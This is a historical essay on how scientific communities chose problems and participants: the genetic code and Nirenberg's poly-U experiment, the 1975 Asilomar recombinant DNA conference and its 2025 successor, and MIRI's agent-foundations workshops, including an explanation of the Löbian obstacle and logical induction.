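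In 1957 they published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, calling their assumptions "too precarious for us to feel much confidence in" without experimental support. Roth writes that the code was an immediate success among scientists anyway, and that for several years researchers looked for results that agreed with it. He gives no examples of experiments that went wrong for this reason, so it is hard to tell how many scientists believed in the scheme and how many only admired it.

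### Twenty test tubes in Bethesda

Marshall Nirenberg, a biochemist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland, found the first word of the genetic code after starting with a different question, whether RNA directs the making of proteins. His only training in genetics was some evening courses, and his colleague Bruce Ames called the plan suicidal. Nirenberg didn't need a grant to do the work at the NIH. In interviews from 1995 and 1996, published as the Office of NIH History's *Synthetic RNA and the Poly-U Experiments, 1959-1961*, he said that nobody would have given him one for work in which he had no experience.

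Nirenberg started from Zamecnik's method. He broke open bacteria and kept the fluid, which can still make protein if it has amino acids and a source of energy. He then destroyed the DNA in the extract, so that it soon used up its own instructions and almost stopped making protein. If production rose again when he added other RNA, that RNA must have been giving instructions. The first success came with RNA from the bacteria's own ribosomes, the particles on which cells assemble proteins. He let out a whoop, although the result was only about 30 radioactive counts above the background.

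Heinrich Matthaei, a German plant physiologist, joined Marshall Nirenberg in 1960. Their next step was to try synthetic RNA of known composition, the simplest kinds of which contained only one base. To test each RNA, they needed twenty solutions, each containing all twenty amino acids but with a different one made radioactive. If a solution produced radioactive protein, the RNA coded for the radioactive amino acid in that solution.

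Matthaei added RNA made only of uracil, called poly-U, to the twenty tubes on 27 May 1961, the date Sharrer gives. Only the tube with labelled phenylalanine produced radioactive protein. Matthaei called Nirenberg with the news. Nirenberg was in Berkeley, California, working on a virus with the biochemist Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat. The experiment didn't prove how many Us specify phenylalanine, but Nirenberg reasoned that two bases could not carry enough information and that the number was most likely three.

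UUU was one of the four triplets that the comma-less code had ruled out first. Anyone who trusted that code would have expected poly-U to do nothing, because every triplet in it is UUU. They would have expected the same of poly-A, RNA made only of A. Nirenberg and Matthaei at first missed poly-A's effect because the protein it produces dissolves in the acid they used to collect their samples, but Severo Ochoa's laboratory in New York later found that it codes for the amino acid lysine. Nirenberg had assumed that some code existed but did not favour any of the proposals, and he described testing synthetic RNA as "the most obvious thing in the world".

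Nirenberg was outside the club, but he had help from other scientists at the NIH. Leon Heppel, one of the few experts on nucleic acids, gave him synthetic RNA from his freezers. Ames supplied filters that shortened a two-day measurement, allowing Nirenberg and Matthaei to do more than five times as many experiments. To prove what the protein was, Nirenberg needed a solvent for it, so he went downstairs to ask where he could look one up. Michael Sela, a visitor from Israel, had found one by accident and never published it. He had just made some and gave Nirenberg a sample. For this experiment, talking to people at the NIH was a better way to get unpublished knowledge than Gamow's mailing list would have been.

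Scientific American's *The Forgotten Code Cracker* reports that by 1966 Nirenberg had identified all 64 triplets, with important contributions from Robert Holley and Har Gobind Khorana. Of these, 61 specify amino acids and three mark the end of a protein. Most of the 20 amino acids have several triplets, so the number of amino acids has nothing to do with how many triplets specify one.

### Cold Spring Harbor and Moscow

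In *Recognition in Moscow and Coming to a Cross Roads*, an interview published by the Office of NIH History, Nirenberg said that he had applied to a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor, where the phage group held its summer course, and been turned down. This must have been the laboratory's June 1961 symposium, on regulation in cells, although he thought it was in 1960. He recalled that the French biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod were the meeting's main speakers, on how cells switch enzyme production on and off, and that he went to Berkeley instead, in the same summer as the poly-U result. The 1960 symposium was about biological clocks.

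The only evidence for the rejection is Nirenberg's recollection more than thirty years later. If it happened, the organisers of a symposium were responsible, not Gamow's club. They probably chose the speakers before Matthaei ran the experiment, when Nirenberg had published almost nothing on the subject. The rejection didn't delay the discovery, because Matthaei was working in Bethesda from instructions Nirenberg had left him. It may have delayed the news, since several of the people who would have cared most were together in June but did not hear about poly-U until August.

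That month Nirenberg spoke at the International Congress of Biochemistry in Moscow, to an audience he remembered as about 25 people. He had told Watson beforehand what he was going to say, but neither Watson nor Crick came. Alfred Tissières, a Swiss scientist who worked with Watson, did come, and told Watson that the data were solid. Crick, a leading member of the club, then went looking for Nirenberg and invited him to repeat the talk in a large symposium that Crick was chairing. He did this even though Nirenberg was an outsider who had just refuted Crick's most elegant theory. About a thousand people heard the second talk. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist Nirenberg had never met, jumped up and hugged him.

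### The club's share of the error

Frank Portugal, who worked in Nirenberg's laboratory and later wrote his biography, is harsher on the club in Circulating Now's *A Tribute to Marshall Nirenberg* (2015). He says that some twenty world-famous scientists formed a private club to solve a major problem and keep others out, and that they never admitted Nirenberg. He is right about the membership, but Nirenberg was still a student when Gamow was recruiting his friends, and Portugal mentions no attempt to join. Crick recalled that authors mailed the club's notes to members as a convenience, because few people were interested in such speculative ideas, and that members sometimes showed them to others. Crick and his colleagues had forty copies made of the comma-less note, twice as many as there were full members, which supports his account.

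The scheme was also private for only about a year. From 1957 anyone could read it and object, but outside readers didn't refute it any faster than the club had. The idea also didn't clearly depend on the club. Crick and Griffith both worked in Cambridge, and Griffith is not on the usual list of members, so they could have had the same conversation if the club had never existed.

The club probably had more influence on what counted as a good answer. Gamow had brought in people who were good with numbers, and until 1961 they had few facts about the code. They could still check whether a scheme gave 20 amino acids, as both the diamonds and the comma-less code did. Crick had already warned in his 1955 note that the number 20 "may be simply an accident", and had discussed codes in which several triplets stand for the same amino acid. The correct answer was therefore circulating in the club a year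 before the comma-less code, but it was less attractive because it didn't explain the number. A biochemist such as Zamecnik might have cared less about that, though he could not have tested any code in 1956 without synthetic RNA and a suitable extract.

Crick and Brenner also helped to correct the mistake. In December 1961, with Leslie Barnett and Richard Watts-Tobin, they published experiments on T4, one of the seven phages in Delbrück's treaty. They used a dye that seemed to add or remove single bases in a gene. If an extra letter X is inserted after the first word of the message CAT CAT CAT CAT, a reader who counts in threes sees CAT XCA TCA TCA, and everything after the change is wrong. Removing a letter further along corrects the rest of the message. Adding three letters close together also corrects the rest, though it garbles the words in between.

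The phage genes behaved this way. One or two added bases destroyed the gene's function, while three often restored it. With a comma-less code, the cell would have resumed correct reading soon after a single extra base, and most of the protein would have been normal. The cell therefore reads bases in threes from a fixed starting point, the possibility that Crick and colleagues had set aside in 1956. The experiment could not show which amino acid any triplet specifies, but work with poly-U had already identified the first match.

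In 1993 Crick called the attempt to solve the code by abstract reasoning "a complete failure". Nobody had found a way to deduce the code from first principles, even after it was known. But he thought that the wrong theories had made him and his friends concentrate on the problem and think of experiments. He had already credited Gamow, the club's president, in his 1955 note, writing that without him "few of us would have tried to do anything about" the coding problem.

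## The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, 1975

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments that molecular biologists had voluntarily stopped the year before. Molecular biology was by then an established field with Nobel prizes and large government grants, and the guests included James Watson and Sydney Brenner from the RNA Tie Club. But the field had no accepted way to judge how dangerous its newest technique was, and most of those who met to agree on one did such research themselves.

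### The experiment that Berg postponed

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. A restriction enzyme cuts DNA at a particular short sequence of bases. One such enzyme, EcoRI, leaves a tail of unpaired bases at each cut, so any two pieces it has cut will stick together, even if one came from a frog and the other from a bacterium. A second enzyme seals the join. Researchers can attach the foreign DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that multiplies inside bacteria, and put the plasmid into *E. coli*. Each time the bacterium divides, it passes on copies of the foreign DNA.

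In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, attended a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor. She told the class she planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, shows that Mertz had wider doubts. As a student at MIT she had heard the biologist Ethan Signer lecture on the eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation. She thought society, not scientists, should decide whether such discoveries were for its benefit.

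In June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids with the enzyme EcoRI and grown the result in bacteria. The participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Paul Berg in charge. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. The letter also called for an international meeting. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium.

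### Who came, and on what terms

Fredrickson (1991) wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg asked others for names but decided the final invitation list himself. Donald Fredrickson ran the NIH when it issued its rules on recombinant DNA research, so he had a stake in the story, but he also used the Academy's archives and the original tapes. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues wrote in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they limited attendance to get a frank discussion. They invited people the session chairmen had chosen, people who were doing or considering such research, and experts who could help assess the hazards. They counted 83 participants from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media, though Fredrickson listed only 16 journalists.

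Reporters could hear everything, on condition that they filed no stories until the conference ended. Lawyers had less time, with one talk on the first afternoon and a small panel on the third evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described how injured workers might sue and mentioned that the secretary of labor might have final authority over the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The lawyers therefore mainly hurried the scientists towards an agreement, though both Dworkin's colleague Alexander Capron and the panel's chairman had told the scientists that the public must have a say.

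InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* notes that public interest groups took no part. One of them, Science for the People, sent an open letter, which participants received on the third morning. Its signers, themselves molecular biologists and bacterial geneticists, did not believe their profession could regulate the work wisely on its own. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

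Signer, whose lectures had influenced Mertz, came closer to an invitation. One of the organisers' working groups asked him about the risks of putting genes from higher organisms into bacteria. He offered to talk about eugenics and about who controls the direction of research, and the organisers did not invite him. The episode shows directly how a guest list can protect an agenda, because the organisers knew what he planned to say when they left him off it.

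### How the question became narrow

Berg and his colleagues had discussed much broader questions before. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes an evening at a 1971 summer school in Erice, Sicily, where about eighty people, including Berg, drank beer and argued until midnight about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. The evening's official subject was the technology's political and social implications.

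David Baltimore, an MIT virologist and one of the organisers, opened the first session by excluding the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of recombinant DNA from the discussion. The remaining question was how to do the experiments without an accident. Baltimore told the audience that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

Even this was almost too much to cover in three and a half days. A working group under Richard Novick presented a long report on plasmids and phages, with detailed restrictions for many classes of experiment. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the group's members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that could cause an epidemic. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium without such restrictions.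 Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

The organisers spent the last night drafting a statement, and on the final morning they had until noon to get it approved. Berg wanted to avoid formal votes, but Brenner forced one by proposing that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. Nearly everyone agreed. The details caused much more trouble, and one member complained that the organisers had "prostituted" his working group's report. As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support it without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The organisers later rewrote the text, using the votes and written comments sent in since the meeting.

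### Matching containment to risk

The final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), is based on the principle that experiments with a higher estimated risk need stronger containment. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment, which Brenner promoted at the conference, uses weakened bacteria that cannot survive outside the laboratory, and vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry the foreign gene) that can grow only in particular hosts.

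The two work well together because an accident requires both to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that one bacterium in a million escapes from a laboratory and one in a million can survive outside. If the two failures are independent, only one in a trillion will do both.

| Estimated risk | Laboratory | Bacteria and vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | No special requirement | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
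| Low | No pipetting by mouth; staff only; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones are available | A frog gene in the safest available bacteria |
| Moderate | Gloves; air pressure below that outside; filters on vacuum lines | Much less able to multiply outside the laboratory | Random pieces of mouse DNA |
| High | Airlocks; showers on leaving; treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory | Giving a highly virulent human pathogen resistance to another useful antibiotic |

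Mouse DNA needed stricter containment than frog DNA because the organisers thought warm-blooded animals were more likely to carry hidden viruses that could infect people. Scientists were to defer some experiments, including those using DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, toxin genes, or more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product.

Biological containment turned an argument about risk into a problem the guests knew how to solve. A group of phage specialists worked late on the second night and had a design for a safer virus by morning. But nobody at the meeting could supply evidence about how laboratory bacteria fare in nature. Berg and colleagues admitted in the *Summary Statement* that little was known about this, though it was fundamental to testing any new organism, and that molecular biologists did not generally do such research. They asked for collaboration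 with ecologists and specialists in infection. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant who voted against the statement, later regretted that the guests had included no "ecologists with a global point of view".

The day after the conference, a new NIH advisory committee held its first meeting and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Novick's report, which had overwhelmed its listeners at Asilomar, later served as a template for the committee's recommendations. At a public hearing on the draft guidelines, Roy Curtiss, who had been at Asilomar, warned that scientists who did this research might seem to have a vested interest in the rules, and suggested consulting a wider range of people. The historian Susan Wright, whom Yi cites, found that critics at the hearing raised three kinds of objection: the experiments were spreading before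 anyone understood the risks, the rules would not bind privately funded laboratories, and the public should have more representation. In July 1976 the NIH published guidelines much as the experts had recommended. They had no force of law, but according to the National Library of Medicine, the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold the money.

### Weapons, people and patents

Baltimore had excluded military uses from the discussion at a time when governments seemed to be dealing with them. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it, according to Cobb (2025) in *If Anything Can Happen,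 It Certainly Will*. A session on weapons is unlikely to have led them to disclose the programme, but it might have made other biologists less confident that the treaty had settled the matter.

Human genetic modification was further off, but the public already connected it with the experiments. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a 1975 *New York Times* report that described recombinant DNA as a long step towards altering human beings, whether to prevent disease or to create "armies of obedient slaves". Many newspaper readers were asking about this prospect, which scientists who wanted to talk only about laboratory accidents did not address.

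Commercial ownership was the most immediate of the omitted subjects. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that bacteria with animal genes might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, saw the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen that the university should seek a patent. Cohen and Boyer both signed the July letter calling for a moratorium. In November, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, naming both men as inventors.

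Yi has reconstructed what happened next from letters in Stanford's files. In January 1975 John Morrow, who had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into bacteria, asked why he was not a co-inventor and how Cohen and Boyer could patent methods that the NIH had mainly paid for. Stanford officials discussed the problem with the university's biochemists in Berg's office and considered abandoning the patent. Berg feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Most participants at Asilomar did not know about the application, but Robert Helling, another of Cohen's collaborators, did. He asked Cohen about it during the conference, and Cohen refused to discuss it.

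Cobb thinks that if the news had come out then, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich quick. That would have been unfair to Berg, who had reservations about patenting academic work, and Cohen told Stanford's lawyer that he would not profit personally. Still, the audience was deciding how far to trust experts' judgement of a technique without knowing that two of those experts stood to become its legal inventors. Cohen later argued that Stanford could use the patent to make companies follow the safety rules. Yi finds little evidence that the technique was effectively regulated in the race for insulin that followed. At UCSF, a researcher cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified.

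The safety rules influenced who won the race to make insulin. They were strict about natural DNA from humans and other animals, and Boyer, who had founded the company Genentech in 1976, wanted to avoid working in the strictest type of laboratory. He arranged for chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch because the rules did not cover synthetic genes. Yi argues that the race might have ended differently without Asilomar. Mertz, who had given up her cloning experiment, and Morrow got no legal recognition as inventors.

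### Means and ends

Historians and sociologists, among them Charles Weiner, Sheldon Krimsky and Benjamin Hurlbut, have criticised the conference for treating a social question as a technical one. They object that the scientists assumed the research should go ahead and asked only how to make it safe. By defining the risk as the accidental escape of a microbe, the scientists also made themselves the only people qualified to assess it. Questions about who would benefit, or who would decide, then seemed off the subject. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, considers the model of self-regulation a more important legacy than any particular rule. He and the Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff have made a similar case about gene editing.

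Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, replied that they had left out the ethical and legal questions deliberately, because time was short and the applications were too speculative, whereas the possible danger to public health was urgent. In a 2004 essay that the biochemistry blog Sandwalk (2007) quotes, Berg questioned whether the format would suit issues on which people are already deeply divided, such as research on fetal tissue and embryonic stem cells. The account of the final morning supports the organisers' decision, since the participants barely agreed on containment and would probably not have agreed on eugenics as well.

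Their point about speculative applications is fair for human genetic modification but not for commerce. By February 1975 a newspaper had described bacterial insulin, Stanford had filed a patent application, and Boyer had been thinking about making hormones for at least several weeks and perhaps a year. Limited time did not force the organisers to exclude Signer either, because they could have kept the vote narrow and still let someone explain what it left out.

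The other questions soon returned as local governments, Congress and the courts took up recombinant DNA. In 1977, protesters at a National Academy forum chanted "we will not be cloned". Watson, who by then thoroughly regretted the moratorium, said, "We are in a rotten mess," according to Distillations. But Congress passed no restrictive law, which Berg and Singer credit partly to the scientists' openness. Local communities in Greater Boston did regulate the work, and they considered a broader set of questions than the conference had. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that this made it possible for the biotechnology industry to operate there. If he is right, the organisers had less to fear from public involvement than they thought.

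### What became of the hazard

The feared epidemics never came. By 1995, after millions of experiments, Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health from the technique. Scientists had also learned that genes move between species in nature, so the experiments were less novel than they had seemed. Participants at a 1977 conference at Falmouth dismissed the idea that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous gut microbe. Biologists then discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium is unlikely to use a random animal gene. The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978.

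Some evidence for this was available in 1975. Anderson and a British colleague presented evidence that the laboratory strain was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria, and Novick's group had considered such calculations, but Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for anyone to reflect on them. He also warns against judging the decision by the later safety record. A precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out not to exist, and the *Summary Statement* said that the barriers should change as knowledge improved. Still, more specialists in infection might have produced milder rules. The guest list may therefore have biased the answer to the narrow question too, toward too much caution, which most critics of the meeting would not have expected.

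### Asilomar as a model for AI

Researchers who worry about other technologies often cite the conference as a success. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, published an investigation of that claim in 2015, two years before AI researchers held their own conference at Asilomar. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) examined whether people had ever dealt successfully with a danger like the one MIRI expected from AI. After talking to Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, she chose six features that make such work look unpromising: the danger is unfamiliar, few eminent scientists are concerned about it, the prediction is complicated, the remedy is useless if the prediction is wrong, there is little feedback along the way, and people must act at least fifteen years ahead.

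Recombinant DNA only partly matched this description. Its risks were about as hard to evaluate as those from AI, and apart from improving laboratory habits, most of the precautions would have been worthless if there were no real danger. But Grace judged the risks less novel, because science already had experience with dangerous microbes, mutants and species introduced from other continents. Berg and his allies were also leaders of their field, whereas AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk when she wrote.

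MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarised Grace's conclusions, which nobody had separately vetted. The dangers behind the conference were fairly immediate and turned out to be "effectively nonexistent", although experts disagree about whether scientists should have realised this at the time. The conference seems to have improved laboratory safety in general, and it plausibly averted regulation. MIRI added that averting regulation is good only if society is better off without it, which Grace did not address. Because the dangers seemed fairly immediate, the case offers little evidence that people can prepare for a distant one. It is better evidence that a few respected scientists can get their colleagues to stop work for several months, provided that funders cooperate and the request is specific.

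### The Spirit of Asilomar, 2025

For the fiftieth anniversary, the historian Luis Campos, the bioengineer Drew Endy and their colleagues brought about 300 people to the same site for four days. Campos told them that people remember 1975 in three competing ways, as responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of science, or as an elitist attempt to escape oversight. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) describes a far more varied guest list than the original, with social scientists, regulators, entrepreneurs and artists, and a group of 60 younger researchers. Cobb, who was a guest, adds that the organisers invited activists, members of Indigenous populations, and people from China and the Global South. Neither China nor the Global South had any participants in 1975.

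The agenda was also wider, with five themes: pathogens and biological weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms into the environment, and public involvement in the technology's future. Biological weapons were the second of the subjects that Baltimore had excluded in 1975.

The 2025 meeting covered so many subjects that participants could not agree on a joint statement, or even on one for each theme. They wrote separate "entreaties" instead, and the organisers published any that about 30 people would endorse, 27 in all. Two were about using genetic engineering in conservation, and both gave the arguments on each side without choosing between them. This fits Berg's view that a wide agenda makes consensus harder, though the 2025 meeting also had twice as many guests as the 1975 one and no moratorium to resolve.

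The wider invitations still left gaps in the discussion. Cobb reports that nobody debated gene drives or the genetic engineering of human embryos, even though critics of gene drives were among the guests. A gene drive spreads a genetic change through a wild population and could wipe out a species of mosquito in a region. There was also little discussion of experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, although the organisers had specifically raised the subject.

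## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's workshops, from 2012

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published Grace's study of Asilomar, held 27 small research workshops between November 2012 and July 2018, all but one in Berkeley, California. Most of the guests worked on mathematical questions about idealised reasoners, a subject MIRI came to call agent foundations. These workshops are unusually easy to examine because MIRI published its guest lists, its reasons for choosing problems and a transcript of an argument with its critics.

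Eliezer Yudkowsky started the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to work on what he called Friendly AI, meaning machines far more intelligent than people that would still act in people's interests. By 2006 the institute mostly did outreach. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, its staff decided in early 2013 that they had done enough outreach and set out to create a research institute and a new field. They began by holding workshops and describing open problems.

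### How MIRI chose its guests

In November 2012, MIRI held a four-person workshop as an experiment. Yudkowsky worked for a week with Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google (MIRI, 2013). They produced a theorem, so MIRI held five more workshops in 2013. For the April workshop, it added eight guests and tried as many problems as it could, to learn quickly which problems were most tractable and which researchers were most likely to contribute later.

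In June 2013 MIRI put an application form online. By the end of the year it had received 227 serious applications and judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those had attended a workshop. About half of the 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI. These newcomers made up roughly a third of the 35 researchers who attended that year.

Fifteen of the 35 had a PhD, nine in mathematics and four in computer science. Three held faculty posts, three were women, and almost all were under 30. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, concluded that the workshops needed more experienced people, who would know the related literature and how to write for academic reviewers.

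MIRI also used the workshops to find staff. Nate Soares, then at Google, studied mathematics from MIRI's list of recommended courses, attended a workshop in December 2013, and later became executive director. Benya Fallenstein, from the University of Bristol, came to four of the five workshops in 2013 and joined the staff. They wrote MIRI's research agenda together.

MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists all 27 meetings, which fall into several series.

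| Workshops | Years | Number | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Probability, and Reflection | 2012–2016 | 9 | Self-reference, decision theory, uncertainty about mathematics |
| Introductory workshops | 2015 | 6 | The same subjects, for newcomers |
| Colloquium series on robust and beneficial AI | 2016 | 4 | Transparency, robustness, specifying preferences, interacting agents |
| Machine Learning and AI Safety | 2016–2017 | 4 | Long-term problems that researchers can model in current systems |
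| Others | 2016–2018 | 4 | Theorem provers, agent foundations, comparing approaches to alignment |

The colloquium workshops were the largest, with up to twenty people according to MIRI. MIRI names the participants of the other 23 workshops, and Yudkowsky attended 17 of them. At two workshops, in May 2014 and August 2016, everyone had been to an earlier one.

### The Löbian obstacle

An AI system that can write programs might build an improved version of itself, which might do the same in turn. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes this as an agent "tiling itself". The problem is how the original agent can trust that its successors will keep similar goals.

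Suppose the agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. Its proofs use a formal system T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules, such as those of ordinary arithmetic. It is considering building a faster successor that uses the same T and follows the same policy. This ought to be the easiest successor to approve.

The agent knows that the successor will take an action b only after proving in T that b is safe. If the successor does b, then, T must prove "b is safe". But the agent needs to know that b really is safe, so it also needs to know that whatever T proves about safety is true. It needs this for every action in advance, because checking each of the successor's proofs would defeat the purpose of building it. If □φ stands for "T proves φ", and φ for any statement of the form "b is safe", the missing step is

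□φ → φ

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove □φ → φ only if it can prove φ.

His argument uses a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then φ". Gödel had shown how to construct such self-referring sentences in arithmetic. The argument assumes that T proves □φ → φ and then proceeds inside T. If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, because a computer could check the proof mechanically. Together with the equivalence, this gives a proof of φ, and by the assumption φ is then true. So if T proves L, then φ. This statement is equivalent to L, so T has proved L. T therefore also proves that it proves L, and φ follows.

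When φ is "0 = 1", the formula □φ → φ means that T never proves a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it does prove a contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The agent could give its successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, but that successor cannot approve another that uses T₀. With n extra layers of such axioms, the line of successors ends after n generations. A reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggested that each agent could check that its successor follows the same rule and will pass it on. The agent would then have to accept "provably safe in T" as good enough, and the reader noticed that its descendants could never improve their basic logic.

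### What came out of the workshops

At the first workshop, participants approached the obstacle by replacing truth with probability. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false". MIRI (2013) credits Christiano with the idea of having a system assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities.

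A sentence G can state that the system gives G a probability below one half. If the system had exact access to its own probabilities, it could not consistently give G any probability. Any value below one half would make G certainly true, so G's probability should be 1, and any other value would make G certainly false, so G's probability should be 0. The four participants required only that the system have access to its probabilities to within any margin of error, however small. It can then give G a probability of exactly one half and remain uncertain whether that probability is slightly lower.

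MIRI called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The proof showed that suitable probabilities exist but gave no way to compute them. MIRI thought a similar approach might get around Löb's theorem, but nobody had yet tried it.

The guests at the April 2013 workshop improved earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma by Patrick LaVictoire, who was among them. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, one strategy is to cooperate only with exact copies of oneself, but then a trivial difference in the code would prevent cooperation. LaVictoire and his colleagues considered a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

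Two such programs cooperate, although one might expect them to wait for each other forever. Let φ be "both programs cooperate". If T proves φ, each program will find the proof and cooperate, so φ is true. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves □φ → φ. T then proves φ by Löb's theorem, the same theorem that stops an agent from trusting its successor. In 2016 Andrew Critch, another of the April guests, extended the result to programs with limited computing power.

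According to MIRI's own records, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had worked on the Löbian obstacle in the summer of 2009, so the workshop guests did not choose that problem. Yudkowsky brought a draft about it to the April workshop and revised it heavily because of the progress made there. In December 2013 the guests made enough progress to fill the seven reports listed in MIRI's *7 New Technical Reports and a New Paper* (2013). One report, by Fallenstein, describes an infinite sequence of sound formal systems, each of which proves the next one consistent.

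Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI published about as much research progress in 2013 as in the previous twelve years combined, although Yudkowsky alone had made more unpublished progress in those years. The workshop tutorials introduced about 35 researchers to the problems but led to less independent work than Muehlhauser had hoped.

MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, came in 2016 and concerns how to be uncertain about mathematics. Most people would give a one-in-ten chance that a very distant digit of π is a 5. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1 and every refutable one a probability of 0, however long the proof. At the July 2013 workshop, the guests had found an obstacle to one way of relaxing this requirement. A system that learns to be certain of true statements of the form "every number has property X" can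 end up giving zero probability to some true statements of the form "for every number there is another such that...".

Soares (2016) explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* how two MIRI papers from earlier that year led to logical induction. One presented a way to respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of two claims that exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The other presented a way to learn patterns, such as that each digit appears about equally often in π. The simplest methods for the two tasks did not work together.

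Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues satisfied both requirements by treating probabilities as prices in a betting market. A bet on a claim pays 1 if the claim turns out to be true. The prices are acceptable if no efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the market kept charging 0.2 for bets that distant digits are 5, a trader could keep selling them and gain 0.1 per bet on average, because about one in ten would pay out. A system with acceptable prices must therefore eventually correct the 0.2 price.

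MIRI does not credit logical induction to a particular workshop, but all five authors had attended at least one. Garrabrant first came in May 2015, from the University of California, Los Angeles. The workshops probably contributed mainly by recruiting people and introducing them to the problem.

### Why these problems

MIRI's staff said they chose problems partly because they could make progress on them. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying good goals, and making an agent that helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein looked for research that was tractable, uncrowded, useful for alignment in particular, and could not safely be left to future AI systems. They considered program verification crucial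 but omitted it, mainly because many people already worked on it. Four of their six topics came from the challenge of building reliable agents, which they thought offered "the largest number of currently tractable research questions".

They also had a reason to think the problems mattered. In *MIRI's Approach*, from 2015, Soares wrote that MIRI looked for problems people could not solve even in a much simpler form. His example was a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to program it, even with unlimited computing power. The program would have to find diamond in its own model of the world, and keep finding it after the model changed from one made of atoms to one based on quantum physics. Chess was in a similar state until Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a computer could in principle play perfectly. A practical program beat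 the world champion about half a century later.

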